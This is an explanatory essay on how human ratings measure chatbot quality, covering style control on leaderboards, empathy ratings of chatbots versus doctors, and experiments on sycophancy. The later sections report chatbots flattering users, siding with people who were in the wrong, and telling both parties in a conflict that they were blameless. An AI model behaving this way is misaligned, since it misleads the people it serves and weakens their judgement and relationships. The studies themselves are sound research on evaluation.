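Style control can show how much a model's position depends on a particular list of features. In RSI Arena's first round, NVIDIA's chatbot led the best of the agents' chatbots by 21 points without style control and by 1 point with it. The regression suggests that people would have had little preference between the two if both had written in the same style. The 21-point lead matters to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is, but a developer who can easily change a chatbot's formatting might learn more from the 1-point lead.

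If a ranking is meant to measure a general capability, such as solving hard problems, evaluators can check whether adjustment brings the ranking closer to that capability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. Controlling for formatting slightly reduced the ranking's agreement with each of the seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. On the broadest benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with the control for formatting and 0.635 with the fullest adjustment.

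On the French arena's live leaderboard, controlling for style moves GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from other evaluations and prior expectations, so it is not independent evidence that the adjustment works. The broadest benchmark didn't include either model.

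Comfort and pleasant prose have no similar benchmark, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the quality before adjusting anything. That decision will vary by request, but a single coefficient for tone makes the same adjustment for every request, so it will be wrong for some of them.

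## Empathy ratings tested against outcomes and choices

Comfort has no benchmark, but therapy outcomes come close to one, since people enter therapy hoping to feel better and researchers can measure whether they do. If empathy ratings reflect something that helps clients, those whose therapists are rated highly should improve more.

On average, higher empathy ratings go with better therapy outcomes. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy. If both follow bell curves, about 59% of clients whose therapists were above the median for empathy would have an above-median outcome, compared with 41% of the other clients. Empathy is therefore a useful but far from reliable predictor of how therapy will go, and the correlation varied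 considerably between studies.

In some of the studies, the client, the therapist or an observer rated how empathic the therapist was. Others tested empathic accuracy, or how correctly the therapist could tell what the client was thinking or feeling. Ratings from each of the three sources predicted outcomes better than empathic accuracy did.

This result is hard to explain if empathy is the skill of reading people correctly and feeling understood is only a sign of it, because a sign doesn't usually predict better than the thing it stands for. It can do so when the thing itself is hard to test, and a client who has spent months with a therapist may know more about the therapist's understanding than an accuracy test can measure. The result is a good reason to prefer ratings to the existing accuracy tests, but it doesn't prove that empathy is only what the client perceives.

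### Counting empathic phrases

Therapists in training learn to make empathic reflections, which are statements showing that they understood what the client just said. For example, a client describes an argument with her sister, and the therapist replies, "You felt she wasn't listening." Raters can identify these statements reliably, so an evaluator who distrusts people's overall impressions might prefer to count them.

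In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) examined 43 samples with 2,710 clients. They found virtually no relation between the presence or frequency of empathic reflections and outcomes within a session, just after it or at the end of treatment. They also cite an earlier review of 14 studies, of which eight found no association with outcome, five found a negative one and one found a positive one.

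Elliott and colleagues probably pulled the average towards zero by entering a correlation of exactly zero whenever a study reported only that its result wasn't significant. Many of the studies also concerned counselling for substance misuse, so the comparison with therapy in general is rough. Still, their explanation is believable. They counted every reflection equally, however well or badly the therapist made it, and they think that whether a reflection helps depends on timing, delivery and adjustment. In one of their transcripts, a therapist guesses wrongly about a client's self-criticism and misses the signs that the client is about to disagree, which causes a small rupture between them.

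These two reviews give some support to the view that approval is the quality being measured. People's impressions of empathy were associated with recovery, while a standard way of expressing empathy was not. A checklist of kind phrases would be a worse measure than those impressions, even though it would be more objective.

### When one person rates both

Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020), in *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, studied 41 consultations between Dutch oncologists and women with incurable breast cancer. After each one, the patient and the oncologist separately rated how much empathy the oncologist had shown, from 0 to 100. The patients' ratings averaged 85 and the oncologists' 62, and the two sets of ratings were barely correlated (0.12).

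Only the patients' ratings were clearly linked to how the patients felt. When a patient rated empathy 10 points higher, her anxiety changed about 7 points more favourably over the consultation, both on scales from 0 to 100. Patients who saw more empathy were also more satisfied and less distressed. This seems to strongly support asking the recipient, but the study was too small to show that doctors' ratings are useless. The estimate for the oncologists' ratings also pointed towards lower anxiety, and its margin of error included the patients' figure.

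A bigger problem is that the patient rated both the doctor's empathy and the outcome. A woman who came home relieved may have remembered her doctor as kinder, whatever the doctor did. Hoffstädt and colleagues mention this halo effect themselves, noting that generally satisfied patients may overlook a doctor's missteps. The effect alone could produce a respectable correlation. If the patient's general mood accounted for 28% of the variance in each rating, and the ratings were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be 0.28, the same as in the psychotherapy studies.

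The client's mood is unlikely to fully explain the link between empathy ratings and outcomes, because observers' ratings also predicted outcomes, and observers don't share that mood. But even with observers' ratings, the cause could still run the other way. Clients who are already recovering may be easier to empathise with, so their therapists would look more empathic without having caused the recovery.

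A patient who mainly wants to feel understood has achieved that goal once they feel understood, whatever happens later. But if a patient wants to be less anxious next month, it matters why feeling understood is associated with recovery. The feeling may itself help patients recover, in which case anything that produces it should help. Or it may only be a sign of a careful therapist, whose care helps in other ways. In that case, a chatbot that learned to produce the feeling without the care would get high empathy ratings but wouldn't help its users recover.

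### Chatbots, doctors and bystanders

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared empathy ratings for chatbots and healthcare professionals responding to real patients' questions or messages. Chatbots were rated higher in 13 studies, and both exceptions were in dermatology. When the reviewers pooled the 13 studies with usable figures, the chatbots led by 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

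These comparisons often used weak human replies. Four of the 15 studies used replies from Reddit, where doctors answer strangers unpaid. In the best known, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathic and only 4.6% of the doctors'. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had assistants code 65 pairs of replies from that study for *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, and the largest difference was that the doctors sounded hurried. Length probably matters too. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the staff's for empathy, but its brief replies had no clear advantage.

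Using these figures and the psychotherapy results to estimate how much chatbots would help patients requires two assumptions. The first is that higher empathy ratings cause better outcomes. The second is that a correlation found among clients and their own therapists also holds for other people's opinions of a written reply. Under those assumptions, chatbots' advantage of 0.87 standard deviations in empathy, multiplied by the 0.28 correlation between empathy and outcome, would leave patients who use them about 0.24 standard deviations better off, which would be a worthwhile gain.

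Howcroft and colleagues note that the raters in these studies were proxies, such as clinicians, medical students, members of the public and patients, who stood in for the person who had asked. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) makes the same point about the wider claim that AI is better than people at empathy, which rests on third parties' judgments of replies to short emotional passages.

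Only the recipient of a message can say whether it comforted them, so bystanders' ratings show how comforting it looks. Even bystanders who share the patient's illness can disagree with those who treat it. In a study of replies to questions about lupus, specialists rated ChatGPT's Chinese-language replies clearly more empathetic than those written by human specialists, while patients saw no reliable difference. For English-language replies, patients rated ChatGPT's 1.32 points out of 10 higher for empathy, while specialists saw no reliable difference.

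Better-trained bystanders wouldn't remove this problem. Kumar (2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges of 200 real conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well with one another overall, though agreement varied with how clear, complex and subjective each aspect of empathy was. Their agreement shows that they applied a standard consistently, but the person with the problem may have a different one.

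Bystanders' judgments have some value, since observers' ratings predicted outcomes in therapy. But someone observing a therapy session can also hear how the client responds, while someone reading one message to a stranger has to imagine the response.

Recipients, too, rate chatbots' replies higher than people's. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made them feel more heard and better understood. Yin and colleagues also varied what they told people about the author, and people found replies somewhat less appealing when they believed an AI had written them.

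### True author and stated author

Researchers separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its byline by varying the two independently. Ruben and colleagues showed each of 1,454 people one medical question and one reply, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT. They told each person, truthfully or falsely, which of the two had written it. Participants imagined that they were the patient and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

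| | Told that a doctor wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Raters scored ChatGPT's replies about 1.0 higher on average than the doctor's. Labeling a reply as the doctor's rather than the chatbot's raised its rating by about 0.3. The two effects added up, so ChatGPT's replies rated highest when they were labeled as the doctor's.

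The effect of the stated author is less consistent across other studies. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tested it using advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first experiment, the authorship label had no reliable effect on any rating, but 31% of the participants couldn't recall their instructions and were excluded. The second experiment repeated the label on every page. People who believed that a human had written the advice rated it higher for overall quality and emotional empathy, but not reliably higher for understanding or concern. The advice was unusual because the researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human.

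Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect with a simpler design, in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that, across nine studies, more than 6,000 participants found the replies more supportive and caring when they believed a person had written them. The gap was widest for replies that stressed shared feeling and genuine care. An article of the same title from the British Friends of the Hebrew University reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply instead of taking an AI's at once.

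Bystanders seem less bothered than recipients by knowing that a reply came from an AI, perhaps because the reply wasn't written to them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people compare replies to other people's experiences. Participants preferred ChatGPT's replies even when labels showed which were which, and even when the human writers were trained crisis helpline volunteers.

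### Whether the label is a bias

Arena hides models' names because a famous name shouldn't affect votes. Treating the author's name on a comforting message as a similar bias and removing it is right only if empathy lies entirely in the words.

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides empathy into recognising what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. According to the article, AI should do well at recognition. But an AI doesn't share the person's experience, so a reply that suggests it does is untruthful. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) call this an obstacle in principle, which better writing can't remove.

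According to Wenger and colleagues, the psychologist Perry (2023) argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* that a person's effort shows that the recipient matters to them. In a talk titled *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt.

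A card that says "Come round any time you need company" means much more from a neighbour than from a double-glazing firm. Someone who values the neighbour's card more hasn't misread the firm's, because the sender is part of what the message offers. An evaluator who covered up the signatures would be judging only how well the cards were written.

The opposite case starts from a less demanding definition of empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and an AI can plausibly do both. Requiring the AI to feel something as well holds it to a stricter standard than health care typically uses. Under this definition, two identical messages are equally empathic, so a preference for the one with a doctor's name on it is a bias.

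Much of this disagreement disappears when the question is specific. The psychologist Mark Davis complains, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, that everybody has a definition of empathy "but nobody agrees", and recommends asking whether people mean understanding, compassion or something else. Festor and colleagues asked separate questions, and the one on emotional empathy was about the author: whether they seem "to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". A chatbot has never been through a break-up, so a rater who learns that a chatbot wrote the advice has good reason to lower the score and would be wrong to ignore the label.

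Participants lowered their rating only from 3.41 to 3.08 on a five-point scale. That is still surprisingly high for an author that has never had a romantic relationship, so many people were probably rating how the words sounded. Festor and colleagues take their results as support for the in-principle argument, which seems too strong, because ratings can show what people believe about an author's feelings but not whether the author had any. The true author made no reliable difference to emotional empathy ratings in either experiment, so readers didn't detect more feeling in the texts written by humans.

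For other questions, the label's effect looks more like a bias. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, people also rated the quality of the same information about 0.2 points higher when they thought a doctor had written it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) similarly found that advice labeled as human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy and 0.28 higher for reliability than advice labeled as AI, but no higher for comprehensibility. People trusted advice less when it had an AI label, which may be reasonable if they can't check it, but an expert who can check it should ignore the label.

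Labeling advice "human + AI" lowered its empathy ratings about as much as labeling it AI alone. If people used the label only to judge how much care had gone into the advice, a doctor's involvement should have made the drop smaller. Perhaps people suspected that the doctor had done very little.

### Choosing people but rating AI higher

Wenger and colleagues let participants choose where their reply came from, whereas the researchers in the experiments above assigned the replies. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from one of two decks of cards, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". After reading it, they rated how empathic it was and how much it made them feel comforted, cared for and validated.

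In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether they would like a person or an AI to reply to each. The researchers then obtained replies to two of these situations, one for which the participant had chosen a person and one for which they had chosen an AI, and the participant returned to rate the replies.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose the human source | AI's lead in ratings |
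|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults, own situations | Members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column is in points on the rating scale, which measured overall response quality in the first study and empathy in the others. In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI higher. On Arena's scale, the choices would put the human source ahead by about 50 to 85 points, while a leaderboard built from the ratings would put the AI first. Both would record rater approval from the same people, collected on the same day or soon after.

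Food researchers know that people don't always choose the products they rate highest. Here the mismatch may arise simply because people chose before they read the reply and rated it afterwards. The choice reflects what they expected or wanted, while the rating reflects what they thought of the words they got. That would mean people underestimate AI and would choose it more often if they learned from experience. In the third study, people chose humans most often when the human replies were best, which may be a sign that experience matters. But that study also used different situations, half of them happy, so the better writing may not be the cause.

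Another possibility is that people want something from a human reply that the rating questions don't cover. Most of the questions were about the message and the feelings it produced. When Wenger and colleagues asked how connected people felt to the responder and how authentic the reply seemed, the AI had no robust advantage over high-quality human replies. Someone could reasonably think the AI wrote the better reply and still prefer to hear from a person, just as a parent may prefer a child's clumsy birthday card to one from a shop.

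The ratings are also less comparable than they look, particularly in the fourth study. Each participant chose one situation for a human to answer and another for an AI, then rated both replies. If people took their hardest problems to humans, the human writers had more difficult situations to answer. Every human writer was also a stranger, so the results don't show how an AI compares with a friend.

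The findings about effort complicate Perry's argument. Participants knew which replies came from an AI, yet they thought more effort had gone into those. They may have answered as though the AI were a person, or may not have considered that the reply took it no effort. But in the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 extra points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI ones. People seem to value effort more when it comes from a human, as Perry's account predicts, but to see less of it in what the average human writes.

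Wenger and colleagues found that people said they felt comforted just after reading the AI's messages, but didn't check whether they were less upset the next day. Their conclusion that people benefit from AI empathy when they experience it therefore still depends on the uncertain step from ratings to outcomes. Choices don't show a benefit either, since people can choose what does them no good. Ratings and choices measure different things, so neither corrects the other. An evaluator should use the ratings to learn which message people find better written, and the choices to learn whom they would turn to.

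### One template, many messages

Evaluators usually judge one message at a time, whichever measure they use. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked at what many such messages have in common. They defined ten tactics that a reader can identify in a text, including paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and disclosing a similar experience. They marked where each tactic appeared in replies to people seeking support on Reddit.

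As usual, raters scored the models' replies higher for empathy. Three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, against 3.71 for human writers with a background in psychology. But most of the models' replies followed the same template, which matched 83–90% of them and 40% of the human replies. A reply that fits the template may begin with sympathy. It restates the problem, says that the feelings are understandable, then gives advice or information and connects it to the person's situation. After some encouragement or reassurance, it often returns to advice.

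Gueorguieva and colleagues had found the template by searching those same replies, so it might have fitted them partly by luck. When they tested it on a new set with three newer models, it still matched 60–83% of the models' replies but only 6% of the human ones, which this time were popular Reddit comments. The humans used a wider range of tactics across messages, though not more per message. In 68% of the Reddit comments, the writer disclosed something personal, which none of the models in the first set did.

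A single rating can't measure repetitiveness that only appears across several replies. Suppose a thousand people each read one reply, and their average rating is 4.2. Someone who asks for comfort every week may, by the thirtieth reply, be able to predict what each paragraph will do, and might rate that reply a 3. The thousand ratings wouldn't show this drop, so evaluators would have to ask the same people for ratings repeatedly to detect it.

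The template isn't necessarily a fault. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Thornton argues that a language model works like an average of many people's guesses, in which individual errors cancel out. If so, the process that removes clumsy remarks also removes the differences between responses, and a person in distress may be glad to accept that. Someone who writes to a chatbot only once won't notice the template, and has lost nothing if approval is the quality itself.

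The models' tactics also raise doubt about whether their replies helped. Paraphrasing appeared in at least 95% of every model's replies, and it is much the same as the empathic reflection that therapists learn. Across 43 samples, the mere presence of reflections barely predicted whether they helped. Elliott and colleagues think a reflection works when the client can confirm or correct it and the therapist adjusts, but in the first set of replies the models asked a question no more than 11% of the time. They wrote single replies of about 150 words, so they had little chance to adjust. A fair test would let the user reply and would measure how the user was doing some weeks later.

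## Helpfulness ratings when the user is wrong

A helpful answer should suit the person who asked and leave them better off. A single helpfulness rating mixes the two. This does little harm when the user is right, because an answer that agrees with them is both welcome and correct. When the user is wrong, they may prefer the answer that helps them least.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt, so anyone who measures it has to decide what the situation calls for. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sorts users' claims by how well the evidence supports them, with separate categories for contested claims, questions of faith or values, and private experiences that nobody else can check. Agreeing with a valid claim is apt, but agreeing with a claim that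 needed correcting is inapt, as is strongly challenging a valid one.

One example is a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts and post fake reviews to destroy the landlord's online ratings. A good reply sympathizes with the tenant's anger but objects to the plan. A tenant who feels understood might give top marks to a reply that endorses both the anger and the plan.

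### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how eleven language models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

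The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments with about 800 participants each, people imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised their conduct. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took users' side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of what they had done.

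People rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. (In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a 9% difference in both of their experiments.) Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. But supportive replies made them less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

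In their comments, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion, and their approval depended partly on that mistake. This makes it hard to accept that the supportive replies were better replies with a bad side effect, as someone who equates approval with quality could say. Someone who thinks only qualified approval counts would discount this approval for the same reason they would discount a vote from someone who hasn't checked the sum.

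It is less certain that the responses harmed users than that users approved of them. In the imagined conflicts, the evidence that the user was wrong was itself a vote by Reddit's readers. In the real conflicts, nobody besides the user judged who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked for conflicts that were ambiguous and fairly minor. Becoming less willing to apologise may not harm someone who did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation, whereas the shoppers who gave hindsight ratings knew how their decisions had turned out.

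The experiments also had no neutral reply, so the difference between the groups could have arisen because support made people more stubborn or because criticism made them more contrite. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounts for some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, though the two studies measured different outcomes. A neutral reply is also hard to write, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

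Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, objected in a letter to *Science* that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may poorly reflect how they behave face to face. Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathic (Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role, since people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute as the comparison because many people see AI as neutral. A close friend might reasonably be more supportive, so a reply that suits a friend could be wrong for someone asked to arbitrate.

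### Accuracy and respect

People may also mark down an honest answer because of how it disagrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told two sycophantic personas to support the user, one of them even if that meant being less accurate. The default persona had no special instructions.

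In one automated test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas and rated it on five-point scales. In the second, 198 people each drafted two emails and revised them using a persona's feedback. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
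|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| General knowledge, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Improvement in emails | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The similar scores for general knowledge show that the instructions mainly changed how the model responded to pressure. In another test, Naveed and Fain described 1,591 conflicts to the model from each side in turn. The strongly sycophantic persona told both parties that they were not at fault in 62.7% of the conflicts, compared with 24.6% for the default and 19.4% for the objective persona. An evaluator can detect inappropriate agreement this way without deciding who was right, because the two verdicts clash.

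Anyone who chose among these personas by their ratings would reject the one least likely to give in to a mistaken user. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap, and it fits the view that approval is only a proxy for quality. People value truthfulness in principle, but they gave the most truthful persona the lowest marks for respect and satisfaction.

The same result fits the view that respect is a real part of quality. The raters discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media. None of these questions has an agreed answer, so the raters had no chance to see the objective persona resist a factual error. It pointed out problems in their reasoning, and if it did so tactlessly, their low ratings for respect were correct, because people are good judges of whether they felt respected in a conversation.

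Trust ratings differ from respect ratings because they involve a prediction about the assistant, which can be wrong. Participants trusted the objective persona about half a point less than the default, although it was much more reliable when a user pushed for a wrong answer. Their trust was therefore probably misplaced, even if their ratings for respect may have been accurate.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so they can't tell whether people disliked the change in agreement or the change in tone. Cheng and colleagues had separated the two in one of the imagined conflicts, where the supportive and critical replies each came in a warm, informal version and a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth made no reliable difference to ratings of quality, but support did. This suggests that, at least in quarrels, people want agreement and not just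 a friendly tone. But a chatty reply can still be condescending, so friendliness is not the same as respect.

The emails did not show whether the less popular persona was more useful. After adjustment for the first drafts, the objective persona's final emails scored 0.03 points higher than the default's, with a margin of error from −0.13 to +0.18. The average improvement across all personas was only 0.30 points, so the study could have missed a worthwhile difference. The tasks were also easy. Participants were complaining about getting the wrong headphones and about a noisy neighbour, and an assistant could agree with both complaints without misleading anyone.

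### How much agreement people like

In Naveed and Fain's discussions, neither sycophantic persona had reliably better ratings than the default. The default matched users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one two-choice test where 50% would be neutral, so people may already have had as much agreement as they wanted.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people can also have too much sycophancy. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to update a belief on new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, to one instructed to be more sycophantic or to no chatbot, and made their final decision.

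The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from their leanings. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also made people's answers more accurate when a question had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

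Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot pointed out enough that people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on the gap between the two groups. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. It also tended to correct fewer of their errors. People therefore rated the better adviser as more useful here, even though the sycophantic one tended to make them more certain of their decisions.

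These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear to, because the studies compared different chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a supportive chatbot to one that disapproved of the user. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, both chatbots were agreeable, and people preferred the milder one. Approval may rise with agreement up to a point and then level off or fall. The tasks also differed. Someone with money to invest has a reason to want new information, while someone describing a quarrel may want to hear that they are a decent person.

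If approval levels off, competition for users won't necessarily produce ever more flattering chatbots. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is consistent with such a limit. But people could still prefer more agreement than is good for them.

### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to choose between chatbot styles and followed some of them for longer. In one experiment, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, for three turns each, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

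People who chose it were particularly likely to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging chatbot more often said theirs had given the most objective advice. The participants apparently knew what they were choosing, and it's reasonable for someone who wants to feel understood to pick the chatbot that makes them feel that way. But an evaluator would be wrong to treat the 54.6% as a measure of which chatbot gave better advice.

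Another of their experiments compared 391 people's ratings of a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support, recognizing the user's strengths and giving a sense of certainty. The two did not differ clearly on practical advice or new perspectives. Yet a separate group said that emotional support and recognition mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI.

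To study repeated use, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical agreement could do harm. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family.

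Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen user from the first group would be less satisfied than one from the second about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and didn't differ clearly in mood. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the result needs another test.

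Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that easily feeling understood raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI with the neutral chatbot, compared with 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. If this explanation is right, a rating collected at the end of a conversation can't capture the harm, because the user would notice it later, when they are with other people. The user might then think less of their friends and still rate the chatbot highly.

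### Whether raters reward flattery

If raters generally preferred flattery, preference training would teach chatbots to flatter. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic. They used a regression to estimate how well features of an answer predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

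Users' beliefs are often true, and an answer should match those. The regression took account of truthfulness, but it still gave a single estimate for all agreement, apt or inapt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead used a language model to classify the claims in each request and to score each answer from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. They applied this to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. For each dataset they calculated

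gap = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

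The overall gaps are small partly because so many pairs were equally agreeable. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% win rate corresponds to about 60 points on Arena's scale, which is enough to interest a developer. However, the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. Prolific similarly estimated in the HUMAINE study that flattering answers have a modest advantage.

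Much of the preference for agreement was justified. When users made valid factual claims, preferred answers agreed more often than rejected ones, by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena's votes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unjustified agreement, the difference shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Raters seem to dislike unjustified criticism at least as much as they like unjustified praise.

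Raters can have a strong preference in particular cases even when the average preference is small. When users made moral claims that the grader considered invalid, Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Some of these groups may be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be around 13 points either way. The difference between the two datasets is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

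There are other reasons for caution. Three language models graded the same answers for inapt agreement, and their grades were only moderately consistent, although all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that their method doesn't extend to advice, taste or values when there is no reference to check an answer against, which excludes many of the subjective requests where approval is most plausibly the quality itself. Three of the study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that showed the least preference for agreement.

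### What the raters were asked

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the datasets to the raters' task. Arena doesn't define "better", so a visitor who has just defended their conduct in a family dispute may choose the answer that takes their side. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's designers wanted to study differences in values, so its raters may have thought more about what a good answer would be.

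The effect of stakes supports the same conclusion. On Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps HH-RLHF's crowdworkers became more careful when a mistake would have been serious, while Arena's visitors became more eager to hear that they were right.

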